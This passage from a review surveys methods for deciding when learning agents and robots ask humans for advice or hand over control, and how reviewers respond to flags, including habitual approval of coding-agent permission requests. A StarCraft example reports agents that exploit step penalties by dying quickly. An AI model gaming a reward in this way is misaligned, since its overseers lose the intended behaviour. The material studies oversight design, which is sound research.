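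Suppose a teacher robot values a narrow shortcut at 90 and a wide aisle at 75 because it can drive the shortcut well. The novice would probably get stuck there, so under its own policy the shortcut is worth 30 and the aisle 60. The teacher's gap of 15 triggers a hint to take the shortcut, and the novice loses 30 points on that run. The hint may still be worthwhile if the novice needs to learn the shortcut eventually, but not if it gets stuck every time and learns only to avoid it. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* gives a related example from basketball, where a chance at a three-point shot is less critical for a beginner, who will probably miss, than for a professional.

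A weak teacher can also hinder a student's later learning. In StarCraft, the student lost a little reward at every step, and one of Taylor's teachers had trained too briefly to win. Its students eventually earned more reward than the teacher, but only by getting themselves killed quickly to end the penalties. This habit made it harder for them to learn to win.

A person can mark the important states before training starts instead of relying on anyone's critic. Spielberg and Azaria (2022) tested this in *Criticality-Based Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, using a grid world where the best route to the goal crosses some mildly harmful "radioactive" squares. The person marked those squares and their neighbors as critical, and the agent asked for advice only there. It learned faster than with importance advising, by a small margin with 200 questions and a larger one with 500. The map was easy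 to draw because the designers knew where the decisive squares were. Because the map never changes, the agent also keeps asking for advice in the marked states after it has learned what to do there.

### Asking in unfamiliar or uncertain states

Measuring a state's novelty doesn't require a good critic, which makes novelty attractive early in training. One way to measure it is *random network distillation*, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another whose random weights never change. The trained network has low error on states like those the agent has trained on and higher error on others, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a state is. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method in a team of three agents with no fixed teacher. Each agent could ask for advice in states that were new to it and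 give advice in states it knew, with a separate budget for each.

Novelty of this kind fades as the student trains, even if the student has never received advice. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, therefore update the second network only on states where the student has received advice. In one grid-world test, the teacher became available a quarter of the way through training. Students that used advice novelty still asked for advice and improved, while those that used ordinary novelty or uncertainty had already settled on a poor policy and failed to learn from the teacher.

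The researchers then compared the methods on five small versions of Atari games, with 50,000 or 250,000 questions in 1.5 million steps. To measure uncertainty, they added noise to the student's network and estimated how much the value of its preferred action varied. The table gives the average difference from early advising, both in final score and in the area under the learning curve:

| When the student asks | Final score, 50,000 questions | Final score, 250,000 questions | Learning curve, 50,000 questions | Learning curve, 250,000 questions |
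|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −35.0% | −33.0% | −42.4% | −29.9% |
| At random | +5.6% | +15.9% | +13.9% | +37.0% |
| When uncertain | +9.7% | +12.1% | +17.0% | +40.1% |
| In novel states | +17.0% | +10.8% | +22.5% | +26.5% |
| In states with novel advice | +20.3% | +17.1% | +23.3% | +31.4% |

With the smaller budget, both kinds of novelty beat uncertainty, and all three beat asking at random. With the larger budget, the agent learned faster by asking at random than by using advice novelty, and its final score was almost the same. Ilhan and colleagues had tuned the thresholds for the smaller budget, which may explain part of the change.

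More advice can also make an agent worse. In a grid world with 50,000 questions in 100,000 steps, early advising performed very poorly because the student spent the first half of training following instructions and got too little practice with its own policy. Asking at random lets the student practice between questions, but it fails when success requires a long series of correct moves. That seemed to be the case in the game Asterix, where random asking with the smaller budget finished about a third below early advising.

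This comparison didn't include an action-value gap, but the Pac-Man study by Amir and colleagues did. It compared a novice's gap with uncertainty and unfamiliarity under the same hint budget, and the three tied when the student alone decided when to ask for hints. However, it measured uncertainty by a narrow spread, a cruder measure than the one Ilhan and colleagues used. Neither study shows that one signal is best in general.

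An agent can also use importance and uncertainty together to decide when to ask for advice. In Pong, Spielberg and Azaria assigned each state a criticality from 0 to 1 that rose as the ball approached the agent's paddle. They measured uncertainty by how much several outputs of the agent's network disagreed. The agent could ask for advice 150,000 times. It needed about 700 games to draw level with its opponent when it used uncertainty alone, about 600 when it asked only if uncertainty exceeded 0.04 and criticality exceeded 0.5, and about 450 when it asked if the product of the two exceeded 0.02. With the product rule, a high value of one can make up for a lower value of the other. For example, if the ball is close (criticality 0.9) and uncertainty is 0.025, the product is 0.0225 and the agent asks. With separate thresholds it would not ask, because its uncertainty is below 0.04. Each result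 is an average of only five runs.

### When the reward itself is uncertain

So far the reward has been known, and the student has learned to earn it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent instead tries to infer the reward from a person's demonstrations, which usually fit many rewards. A person who puts a vase in the middle of a table may want it in the center, anywhere on the table, or next to a particular cup. In *active* inverse reinforcement learning, the agent chooses which situation the person should demonstrate next.

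Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the situation where the agent's current policy could lose the most. Their algorithm draws many rewards that fit the demonstrations, with likelier rewards drawn more often, and plans a policy π for the most probable one. For each state s and each sampled reward R, it calculates the loss

$$V_R^{*}(s)-V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

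which is the value of the best policy under that reward minus the value of the agent's own policy. The agent asks about the state where the 95th percentile of this loss is highest. It adds the answer to the demonstrations and repeats the process until the highest loss falls below a chosen limit, such as 5% of the best achievable return.

Suppose the warehouse robot considers two rewards. Under reward A, which it considers 80% likely, only deliveries count. Under reward B, it also loses points for driving close to people. It plans for reward A, and we can look at one choice in each of three places:

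| Place | Values under A | Values under B | Gap under A | Chance that the robot's choice is wrong | Largest plausible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing area | through 90, around 80 | through 30, around 80 | 10 | 20% | 50 |
| Two empty aisles | left 90, right 89 | left 88, right 90 | 1 | 20% | 2 |
| Practiced ramp | 90, 20, 10 | 90, 20, 10 | 80 | 0% | 0 |

The gap under the most probable reward is widest on the ramp, but both rewards agree on what to do there, so an answer would teach the robot nothing about the reward. Asking where the best action is most uncertain leaves a tie between the packing area and the aisles, while the risk-aware rule selects the packing area. If the person always chooses the best action and says to go around, the robot can rule out reward A and will keep away from people everywhere else too.

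An older method by Lopes and colleagues directs questions to the states where the best action is most uncertain. In simulated grids, the risk-aware questions reduced the policy's loss faster. In one illustration, the older method used its second question on squares from which every route crossed the same unknown terrain, so the answer could not have helped. In another test, random questions required 3.45 times as many demonstrations on average to bring the worst loss close to zero. The largest loss the risk-aware method can find is still limited by the rewards it considers. If no candidate reward takes people into account, the method will treat the packing area as safe.

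### Guarantees when mistakes are irreversible

Learning by trial and error assumes that the agent can recover from its errors. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe an agent with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell them apart from what it knows, so it has to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, even with access to a mentor, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

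The guarantee becomes possible under two main assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for an agent to learn when mistakes are harmless. The other, *local generalization*, is that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. If μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and m(s) is the mentor's action there, then for any two states s and s′

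$$\big|\mu(s,m(s))-\mu(s,m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

where L is a constant. If L is 0.02 per meter, then copying what the mentor did 3 meters away changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 6 percentage points.

An ordinary learner first proposes an action. The algorithm then finds the nearest state where it asked for help because the state was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that action. If that state is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor says. The agent doesn't need to know L or observe any rewards, but it needs a reliable way to measure how far apart two states are.

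Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that both the share of decisions on which the agent asks and its average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor approach zero as the number of decisions, T, grows. This holds with infinitely many possible states and without ever resetting the agent. The bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, a million decisions would allow about 32,000 questions with one dimension, 100,000 with two and 530,000 with ten. At ten decisions a second, a robot with a ten-dimensional state could be asking about more than half of its decisions after 28 hours. The real number may be lower, since this is only an upper bound, but the proof doesn't promise a small review budget.

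The mentor must also answer before the agent acts and follow the same policy throughout, which a tired reviewer may fail to do. The agent learns to do about as well as the mentor, so it can inherit the mentor's mistakes. The measure of distance also has to reflect danger. If the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 millimeters, a measure based on size alone would place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters close together despite their different risks.

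Skipping questions in unfamiliar states where the estimated action-value gap is small would lose the guarantee, because the critic has no experience of those states and its estimates may miss a fatal action. It is safer to use the gap to decide which unfamiliar states the mentor should see first, provided that the agent can wait in the others until the mentor answers.

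## Handing over control during operation

An agent that only asks for advice stays in control, but after a handover a person may remain in control for some time. The builder therefore needs one rule for passing control to the person, another for passing it back, and a measure of how much of the person's time the handovers take.

Most of the evidence comes from *interactive imitation learning*, in which a robot learns to copy a person who takes over when it struggles. Many of these methods are named after DAgger, an early algorithm that added an expert's corrections to the training data. Some of the systems also ran with a person on call after training, which is closer to ordinary operation.

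### Setting the threshold from a budget

Suppose the warehouse builder has logged a score for 10,000 of the robot's past decisions, and people can handle about 1% of decisions. The builder sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the 100th highest. In general, if people can handle a fraction α of decisions, the threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of past scores. The method works for any score, and Karino and colleagues set their top-10% cut-off the same way.

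The quantile controls the share of steps with a high score, which can differ from the number of handovers. The 100 highest scores may lead to only five handovers if they fall in five unbroken stretches, or to a hundred if they are scattered. The budget also holds only while the robot's work resembles the log. On a bad shift, the robot will hand over control more often than planned, which is probably what the builder wants but may be more than the staff can handle.

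*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) sets thresholds this way for two scores, risk and novelty, and the robot calls a person when either score exceeds its threshold. In a simulated task with a budget of 1%, novelty triggered a handover at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, so together they used almost twice the budget. A builder using two scores can avoid this by giving each half the budget.

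### Handing control back

With a single threshold, control can flip back and forth. Suppose the robot requests help whenever its score exceeds 0.30. The person steers until the score is 0.29, the robot resumes, the score rises to 0.31, and the robot requests help again. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, a stricter condition for handing control back than for requesting help. In ThriftyDAgger, a robot with a 1% budget requests help when its risk is among the highest 1% of past values, but it resumes only when its risk is below the median and its proposed action is close to the person's.

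In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) tested handovers in both directions on a two-armed robot that had to open a box. In 10 of 20 attempts per method, they moved the box five centimeters to make the robot's grasp fail. A monitor with one novelty threshold detected 8 of the 10 failures, but only 16% of its handovers to the operator were warranted, because it often gave control straight back to the operator after the robot resumed. Making the monitor wait longer before it returned control to the robot only delayed these repeat handovers. A second monitor never returned control to the robot, because the robot's proposed actions kept differing from the operator's during the recovery.

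Tang and Zhi's system compares camera images and planned movements with those from successful runs. It calls the operator when the match is among the worst 5% seen in separate successful demonstrations, and returns control only when the match is better than the worst 30%. Either condition must hold twice in a row before control switches. The system made every switch correctly and never interrupted the ten undisturbed attempts, but it was tested on only one task with few attempts.

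### Counting switches as well as steps

Each handover takes time even if the person then does very little, because the person has to stop other work, look at the scene and later return to what they were doing. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

$$B=C\,(L+I)$$

where C is the expected number of handovers to the person, L is the delay from switching in both directions, and I is the average number of actions the person takes per handover. One action takes one time step.

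Suppose each handover has a delay of 10 steps and the person takes 100 actions in total. With 5 handovers of 20 actions each, the burden is 5 × (10 + 20) = 150 steps. With 20 handovers of 5 actions each, it is 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 steps. Counting only the person's actions would give 100 in both cases.

The formula shows why a builder might accept longer interventions. A strict condition for returning control increases I, but it can reduce C by more. The formula leaves out the time a person spends watching for trouble, so it can't fairly compare a robot that calls for help with one that someone has to monitor constantly.

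### ThriftyDAgger and the value of the robot's own action

ThriftyDAgger's critic estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal after a given action. The risk score applies this estimate to the action that the robot's policy π has chosen:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(s)=1-Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big)$$

Discounting can make a robot that is far from its goal look risky even when it is doing well. At γ = 0.99, a robot certain to succeed in 100 steps has a risk score of 0.63.

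Hoque and colleagues trust the critic only in states similar to its training data, so a novel state triggers a handover whatever the critic estimates. They measure novelty by training several policies on different samples of the demonstrations and calculating how much the policies' proposed actions vary. Using novelty alone would miss states that are familiar but difficult. For example, in their simulated task, a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder, and it can wedge the ring against the side in a position it has seen many times.

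Each method was trained for 10,000 steps, and the resulting robot was then tested alone and with a person on call. In SafeDAgger, the robot calls the person when it predicts that its action would differ too much from theirs. LazyDAgger adds a stricter condition for returning control to the robot. In HG-DAgger, the person watches constantly and decides when to take over. The last two columns cover only successful runs with help available.

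| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Handovers per run | Human actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 4.00 | 19.5 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 1.73 | 12.6 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.15 | 17.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 | 21.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.39 | 9.8 |

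With a delay of 10 steps, the burden per successful run is about 35 for ThriftyDAgger, 30 for LazyDAgger and 60 for SafeDAgger. LazyDAgger's lower burden doesn't make up for its robot failing in 9 of 20 runs. ThriftyDAgger's robot may have learned more partly because it received more help. The person took an average of 44 actions per successful run while training it, compared with 13 to 20 for the other three methods.

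The last two rows matter most for anyone who wants to rely on a critic. With help available, the version that used only the value estimate succeeded in 12 of 20 runs, while the version that used only novelty succeeded in 18. The comparison is rough, because each version had trained its own robot and the value-only version called for help much less often, but it does not support monitoring values alone.

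On a physical surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10. With human help, both succeeded in all 15, with an average of 0.4 handovers per run. Fifteen attempts are too few to tell which method is better, but ThriftyDAgger did as well without anyone having to watch the robot constantly.

In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session and the person found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs for LazyDAgger, the next best method that called for help. ThriftyDAgger also required fewer handovers (7.9 against 10.0) and fewer human actions (179 against 220). HG-DAgger's robots completed 5.1 tasks as well, although its users had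 no card game to distract them.

All of these results concern the *level* of one action's value. Suppose the warehouse robot is on the ramp, where its actions are worth 90, 20 and 10. Its risk is 10% if it proposes the best action and 80% if it proposes the second best, but the spread is 80 in both cases. ThriftyDAgger can detect the bad proposal because its policy learns from demonstrations and its critic learns from outcomes, so the critic can assign a low value to an action the policy proposes. But as with any failure score, using the risk score would also send a person to the hopeless slide.

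### Learning where an expert would step in

Another approach is to learn when an expert would take over. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) lets the robot act only if its action is close to the expert's and an ensemble of its policies agrees on what to do. This rule can keep a learning robot safe, but it hardly reduces the expert's work because, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out, the expert has to provide an action at every time step.

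Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train a substitute Q-function to predict when the robot and the expert will disagree. Their method, AIM, assigns −1 to each action the expert took and +1 to the action the robot would take in the same state, if the two differ enough. A temporal-difference update passes these scores back to earlier steps, so the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. The robot has no access to the task reward, so the Q-function estimates how likely an expert is to intervene rather than how much reward an action will bring.

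In AIM, the expert watches the first two runs. The robot then calls the expert whenever its score is above the 95th percentile of scores for stored states, and it resumes when its action is close to the expert's. AIM recalculates the percentile as the robot learns, so about 5% of the stored states are always above the threshold, however good the robot becomes. The expert's workload can therefore fall only if interventions get shorter or the robot stops visiting those states.

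Cai and colleagues compared methods in a driving simulator and a grid world, with at most 2,000 steps of expert involvement:

| Method | Driving success | Grid-world success |
|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| AIM | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The expert itself | 0.84 | 0.78 |

In the grid world, AIM used only about 400 expert steps, while the other two methods used all 2,000. In a simple driving scene, AIM called the expert only near traffic cones and a roadblock, while ThriftyDAgger also did so on clear stretches of road. Without the backward passing of scores, AIM's driving success fell to 0.57, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's.

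The expert was a trained network, not a person. During the first two runs, it stepped in whenever its action differed enough from the robot's, which is the pattern AIM assumes. People may behave differently. *Q-OIL* found that they tend to take over when progress stalls. It also ranked six learning methods by how well they did with each type of simulated supervisor, then compared the rankings with results from real people. A supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking as real people. The ranking from one that stepped in when the robot's action was poor matched less closely. AIM's advantage over ThriftyDAgger might therefore be smaller with a human expert.

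Records of real takeovers can improve a critic's warnings. *ValueFormer* (2026) trained one critic on manual annotations and another on the same annotations plus takeovers, then tested both on 24 new runs. With false alarms on 5% of frames, the critic trained with takeovers flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted, while the other flagged 35%. Its median warning came 2.4 seconds before the takeover, compared with 1.2 seconds for the other critic. The test counted a moment as a mistake if the operator took over, so it measured agreement with the operator and would miss any failure the operator overlooked.

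### Calling when progress stops

A system can also monitor progress directly. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate from camera images how much of a task the robot has completed. The robot calls for a human if the estimate drops sharply over the last 75 steps or shows no upward trend over the last 225. The rule doesn't use the policy's internal workings, so it needs no adjustment when the policy changes.

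On four real-robot tasks, the average success rate without help rose from 49% to 64% after two rounds of training on the operator's corrections. It reached 55% with a method based on the policy's uncertainty and 53% with ThriftyDAgger, which often requested help during successful runs. Each figure is based on 80 attempts, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

Tracking progress detects failures late. In four simulated tasks, the settings that reached at least 95% balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs left alone) raised the alarm after 30% to 45% of the allowed time. The researchers warn that the method is poorly suited to dangerous tasks or failures that are hard to undo. *UniIntervene* (2026) also responds to sustained stagnation, but it starts from the estimated value of continuing the current action.

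### Comparing the value of asking with the value of continuing

None of these scores estimates whether the person's help will improve the outcome. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its robot explores tunnels and similar spaces, and a person can help by placing a waypoint for it to drive to. A critic uses the robot's recent movement, local map and alert history to estimate one value for asking for help and another for continuing. The difference between these values resembles the intervention advantage.

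The critic learned offline from 134 simulated missions, using conservative Q-learning. The same network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person intervened. Learning these predictions helps the network represent the situation, but they aren't used to decide when to ask for help.

With this reward, the robot could learn to ask for help where it doesn't need it, because the formula doesn't subtract the progress that the robot would have made anyway. The robot earns between 6 and 11 points if it covers new ground after asking for and receiving help, and 1 point if it does so without asking. To check whether help made a difference, the researchers replayed 40 randomly chosen states with and without an intervention. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square meters more with help.

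The tests used simulated users modeled on 27 real operators. Compared with a rule that raised an alert after a fixed period of little movement or exploration, the learned system increased the area explored from 199 to 232 square meters with expert users and from 190 to 217 with novices. The average time to recover after an alert fell from 71 to 29 seconds for experts and from 101 to 41 for novices. The system also did better than a rule that requested help whenever predicted progress was low without it and high enough with it. Real people don't always respond at once, as the simulated users did.

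In the physical study, 20 people supervised a four-legged robot outdoors while also checking its object detections:

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square meters) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned system's improvement in recovery time was not statistically significant. Most participants were novices, so the evidence that experts benefit comes only from the simulation. The physical study also left out the stronger alternatives tested in the simulation. It therefore shows that a learned rule can outperform a simple timer with real people, but not which part of the learning caused the improvement.

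### Requests before irreversible states

Waiting for evidence of failure is unacceptable if nobody can undo the result. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, studied simulated robots that can get permanently stuck, for instance by knocking an object off a table. The critic learns to assign a very low value to any action that leads to an irreversible state:

$$Q=\frac{R_{\min}-\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

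R_min is the lowest reward in the task and ε is an extra penalty. If rewards run from 0 to 1, with ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, then this value is −100.

The person has to label only a small fraction of the states. Once a run becomes irreversible it stays that way, so the person can find the turning point by checking the middle of the run, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. A run of 25,000 steps takes about 15 checks. On two object-handling tasks, the robots needed 80 and 124 interventions during training, or about one every 25,000 steps.

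The robot learns to avoid irreversible states, but it calls for help only after a classifier labels its current state irreversible. This works when a person can put an object back on the table, but not when the robot has driven off the ramp. To get an earlier call, a builder could stop the robot before it acts if the critic's value for the proposed action is close to −100, though Xie and colleagues didn't test this. Their classifier may also fail to recognize kinds of irreversible states that the robot hasn't yet encountered.

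The spread would be wide in any state where one available action leads directly to an irreversible state. In the example, it would be at least 100 if another action avoided that state. But a robot arm holding a mug can nearly always drop it, so a rule based on the spread would call a person throughout the task. Using the value of the proposed action instead would call a person only when the robot was about to let go in the wrong place.

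### One person and several robots

A threshold that suits one robot can overwhelm a person who supervises many. If 12 robots each make ten decisions a second and flag 1% of them, the person receives 1.2 flags a second. Requests for help can also overlap. If each robot needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of three robots will need it at once 3% of the time. With 12 robots, that rises to 34%. The system then has to decide which robot the person should help first.

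In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) learned this ranking from the operator's own choices. They let each person manage four simulated robots and recorded which robot the person chose to control. A model then learned a score that explained these choices. With 12 robots, it switched the person every 15 steps to the robot with the highest score.

The model treats each choice as a comparison, because a robot that the person ignored may still have needed help, only less urgently than another. In tests with a simulated operator, each robot's true score was the value of letting the operator drive minus the value of letting the robot continue, which is the intervention advantage without the penalty for switching. The model picked the robot with the highest true score 79% of the time, compared with 32% for a simpler classifier that treated every ignored robot as needing no help.

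Twelve people then managed 12 robots each, with and without the model's help. The robots earned significantly more reward when the model chose, and participants found the job easier. But the model can at best reproduce the operator's judgment, so it would also learn to neglect any danger the operator neglects. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) describes other ways of assigning people to robots, such as weighing benefits against drawbacks or estimating how soon each robot will stop.

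### Evidence about the spread itself

Several of these systems use values successfully, but mostly not the spread. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the variance of the return after the agent's chosen action. Karino and colleagues subtracted this part of the uncertainty to isolate the effect of the choice. In grid worlds, calling an expert where this variance was high used a limited number of calls at least as well as a method that had practiced with the expert thousands of times. In the fully visible grids, the robot often slipped in a random direction but the expert never did, so the expert could help even where the robot had already chosen the right direction.

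The warehouse example shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose the robot proposes its best action in each state, and a delivery has a return of 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the chance of success is p percent, the variance of the return is p(100 − p).

| State | Action values | Spread | Risk of the proposed action | Variance of the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 90, 89, 88 | 2 | 10% | 900 |
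| Practiced ramp | 90, 20, 10 | 80 | 10% | 900 |
| Glass door | 80, 60, 30 | 50 | 20% | 1,600 |
| Already sliding | 6, 5, 4 | 2 | 94% | 564 |

The person would take control at the ramp if handovers were based on the spread, at the slide if they were based on the risk score, and at the glass door if they were based on the variance. Evidence that one value-based score works well is therefore only weak evidence that another will, even when both come from the same critic.

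None of the comparisons for ThriftyDAgger, AIM, AutoIntervene, Reward-DAgger or the exploration robot includes the spread, so they can't show whether it would have done better or worse. The closest controlled comparisons are still the advice experiments in Pac-Man and the tests that disturbed game agents, and neither involved a person taking control of a working system. Results may also vary from task to task. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to yield control and take it back in 19 simulated environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a nearly optimal rule trained with access to the expert and the test conditions.

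A fair test could start from ThriftyDAgger and change only the risk score. One version would call the human when the spread between the best and worst actions' estimated values was wide, another when the proposed action was worth much less than the best alternative, and a third at random. All would keep the same critic, budget, novelty rule and condition for returning control. The spread would be at a disadvantage because the critic has little evidence about the worst actions. The novelty rule wouldn't correct this because it detects unfamiliar states, and the lowest-valued action can be unfamiliar even in a state the robot has visited often.

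## What reviewers do with flagged decisions

Even if the spread performed best in such a test, its usefulness would depend on how people respond to flags. The user studies of ThriftyDAgger and the exploration robot measured how well people and robots performed together, which doesn't show what a person concludes from a flag or its absence. Other experiments examine this more directly, although only some involve action values.

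### Learning where an agent's sense of danger is wrong

Huang and colleagues proposed showing people an agent's critical states before they start to supervise it, and tested the idea in two experiments with participants recruited online.

The first used Pong and had 72 participants in six groups. Everyone began by judging which of six game positions were critical. Five of the groups then saw a few positions that a policy supposedly treated as critical, along with its move in each. The researchers made up these sets so that each contained at most one error: a missing critical position, a harmless position that didn't belong, or a wrong move. The sixth group learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. Finally, everyone said whether they would take control in each of the six positions.

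People who saw a wrong move in a critical state trusted the policy less than people who saw the set without errors. They were also less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for all three). Missing and spurious critical states did not clearly lower these ratings. They may have made people somewhat more likely to take control when it mattered, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Nearly half of the people who had seen the policy act correctly in a critical position still took control in a similar one. With about 12 people per group, the experiment could detect only large effects.

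The second experiment had 60 participants and used two trained driving policies. One crashed about once in 700 steps and the other about once in 640, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. For each policy, the researchers took the 10% of states with the widest gap between the best action and the average one. They sorted these states into ten groups by similarity and showed some participants the state with the widest gap in each group. Other participants saw randomly chosen states or a one-minute recording of each policy.

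People who had seen the critical states were more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. Those who had seen critical states also tended to rate the better policy higher, but the differences in trust weren't statistically significant. They agreed significantly more with the better policy's set of critical states (p = 0.01).

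This is evidence that a gap can help people tell two agents apart, but it comes from a single pair of policies. People who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take control from either policy in dangerous situations. Both policies crashed regularly, so some of that extra trust may have been misplaced.

The method works best as a check before deployment. If a car treats an empty crosswalk as critical, a passenger may decide not to ride in it. A passenger who accepts the car can still learn when to watch it closely, such as when a pedestrian crosses outside a crosswalk, if the car has shown no sign of treating that situation as critical.

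### Why a missing flag is harder to notice

A person can judge a wrong flag by looking at it, but to notice a missing one, they have to think of the situation independently and realize that the agent never flagged it. Huang and colleagues suggest that participants in the Pong study assumed the policy could also handle critical positions they hadn't seen.

A short summary makes this even harder. In the driving study, people saw ten of the 1,000 states with the widest gaps. If none of the ten contained a particular hazard, people couldn't tell whether the policy had missed it or whether it appeared in one of the other 990 states.

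A builder can reduce this problem by first asking people to list the situations they consider critical, then looking up the agent's estimated gap in each one. If the warehouse staff name the glass door and its estimated gap is 2, the error is easy to see. This works only for hazards that somebody thinks to list.

### Comparing agents by their most important moments

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that picks the states with the widest spread, also helps people compare agents, at least when the agents differ a lot. In its first user study, people who saw its summaries were more likely to choose the better Pac-Man agent. Amitai and Amir found that it also helped people compare agents of very different skill in the game Frogger.

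HIGHLIGHTS worked less well when all the agents were fairly good. Amitai and Amir had 74 people compare three Frogger agents with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Those who watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to pick the better agent in each pair. Some thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

Amitai and Amir's alternative shows moments when two agents would act differently. It runs each agent for a few steps from that moment and ranks the disagreements by how much the resulting states differ in value. People who saw these summaries did significantly better on all three pairs. This suggests that a flag should show the reviewer where the alternative action leads, because a clip of the agent's own choice leaves the reviewer to imagine that outcome.

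Written summaries are another option. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), which later appeared as *From Actions to Words*, used a language model to describe an agent's behavior from a record of 50 runs. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS videos. But when people had to match a summary to one of three agents, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats. For one agent, readers of the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. Choosing a display by what reviewers like could therefore make them more confident without making them more accurate.

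### Approval by habit

A person can read a summary once but has to review flags throughout the day. The best recent data on this kind of repeated review come from coding agents that ask for permission before they run commands or change files. These requests don't depend on action values, but the person answering them does the same job as a flag reviewer.

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused fewer of them as the number of earlier prompts grew. The company's usage data suggest that people pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of requests to run a single action but 39% of the plans it proposes. The difference shows that users don't approve everything they see, but it may arise because plans are wrong more often or because people have more opinions about them.

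Quick approval is common. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%) and at unexpected requests (64%).

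Being careful in general, or knowing the risks, doesn't seem to prevent people from approving actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often did this for at least one type of action. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. The difference between these last two groups remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect that more warnings would lead to closer review, though it doesn't show that knowing about problems makes people less careful.

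Some of this may reflect a change in how users oversee agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues cite data showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that some monitor its work generally instead of approving each action.

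*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth. Approval of changes written by humans in the same projects fell over the same period, so a general increase in leniency doesn't explain the rise.

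Yu and colleagues favor habit as the explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents may have improved. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change. Quick approval can also be reasonable if most flags are false alarms. A person who reviewed flags like those in Beamrider, few of which came just before a loss, would soon stop expecting a loss to follow a flag.

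### Whether fewer flags are enough

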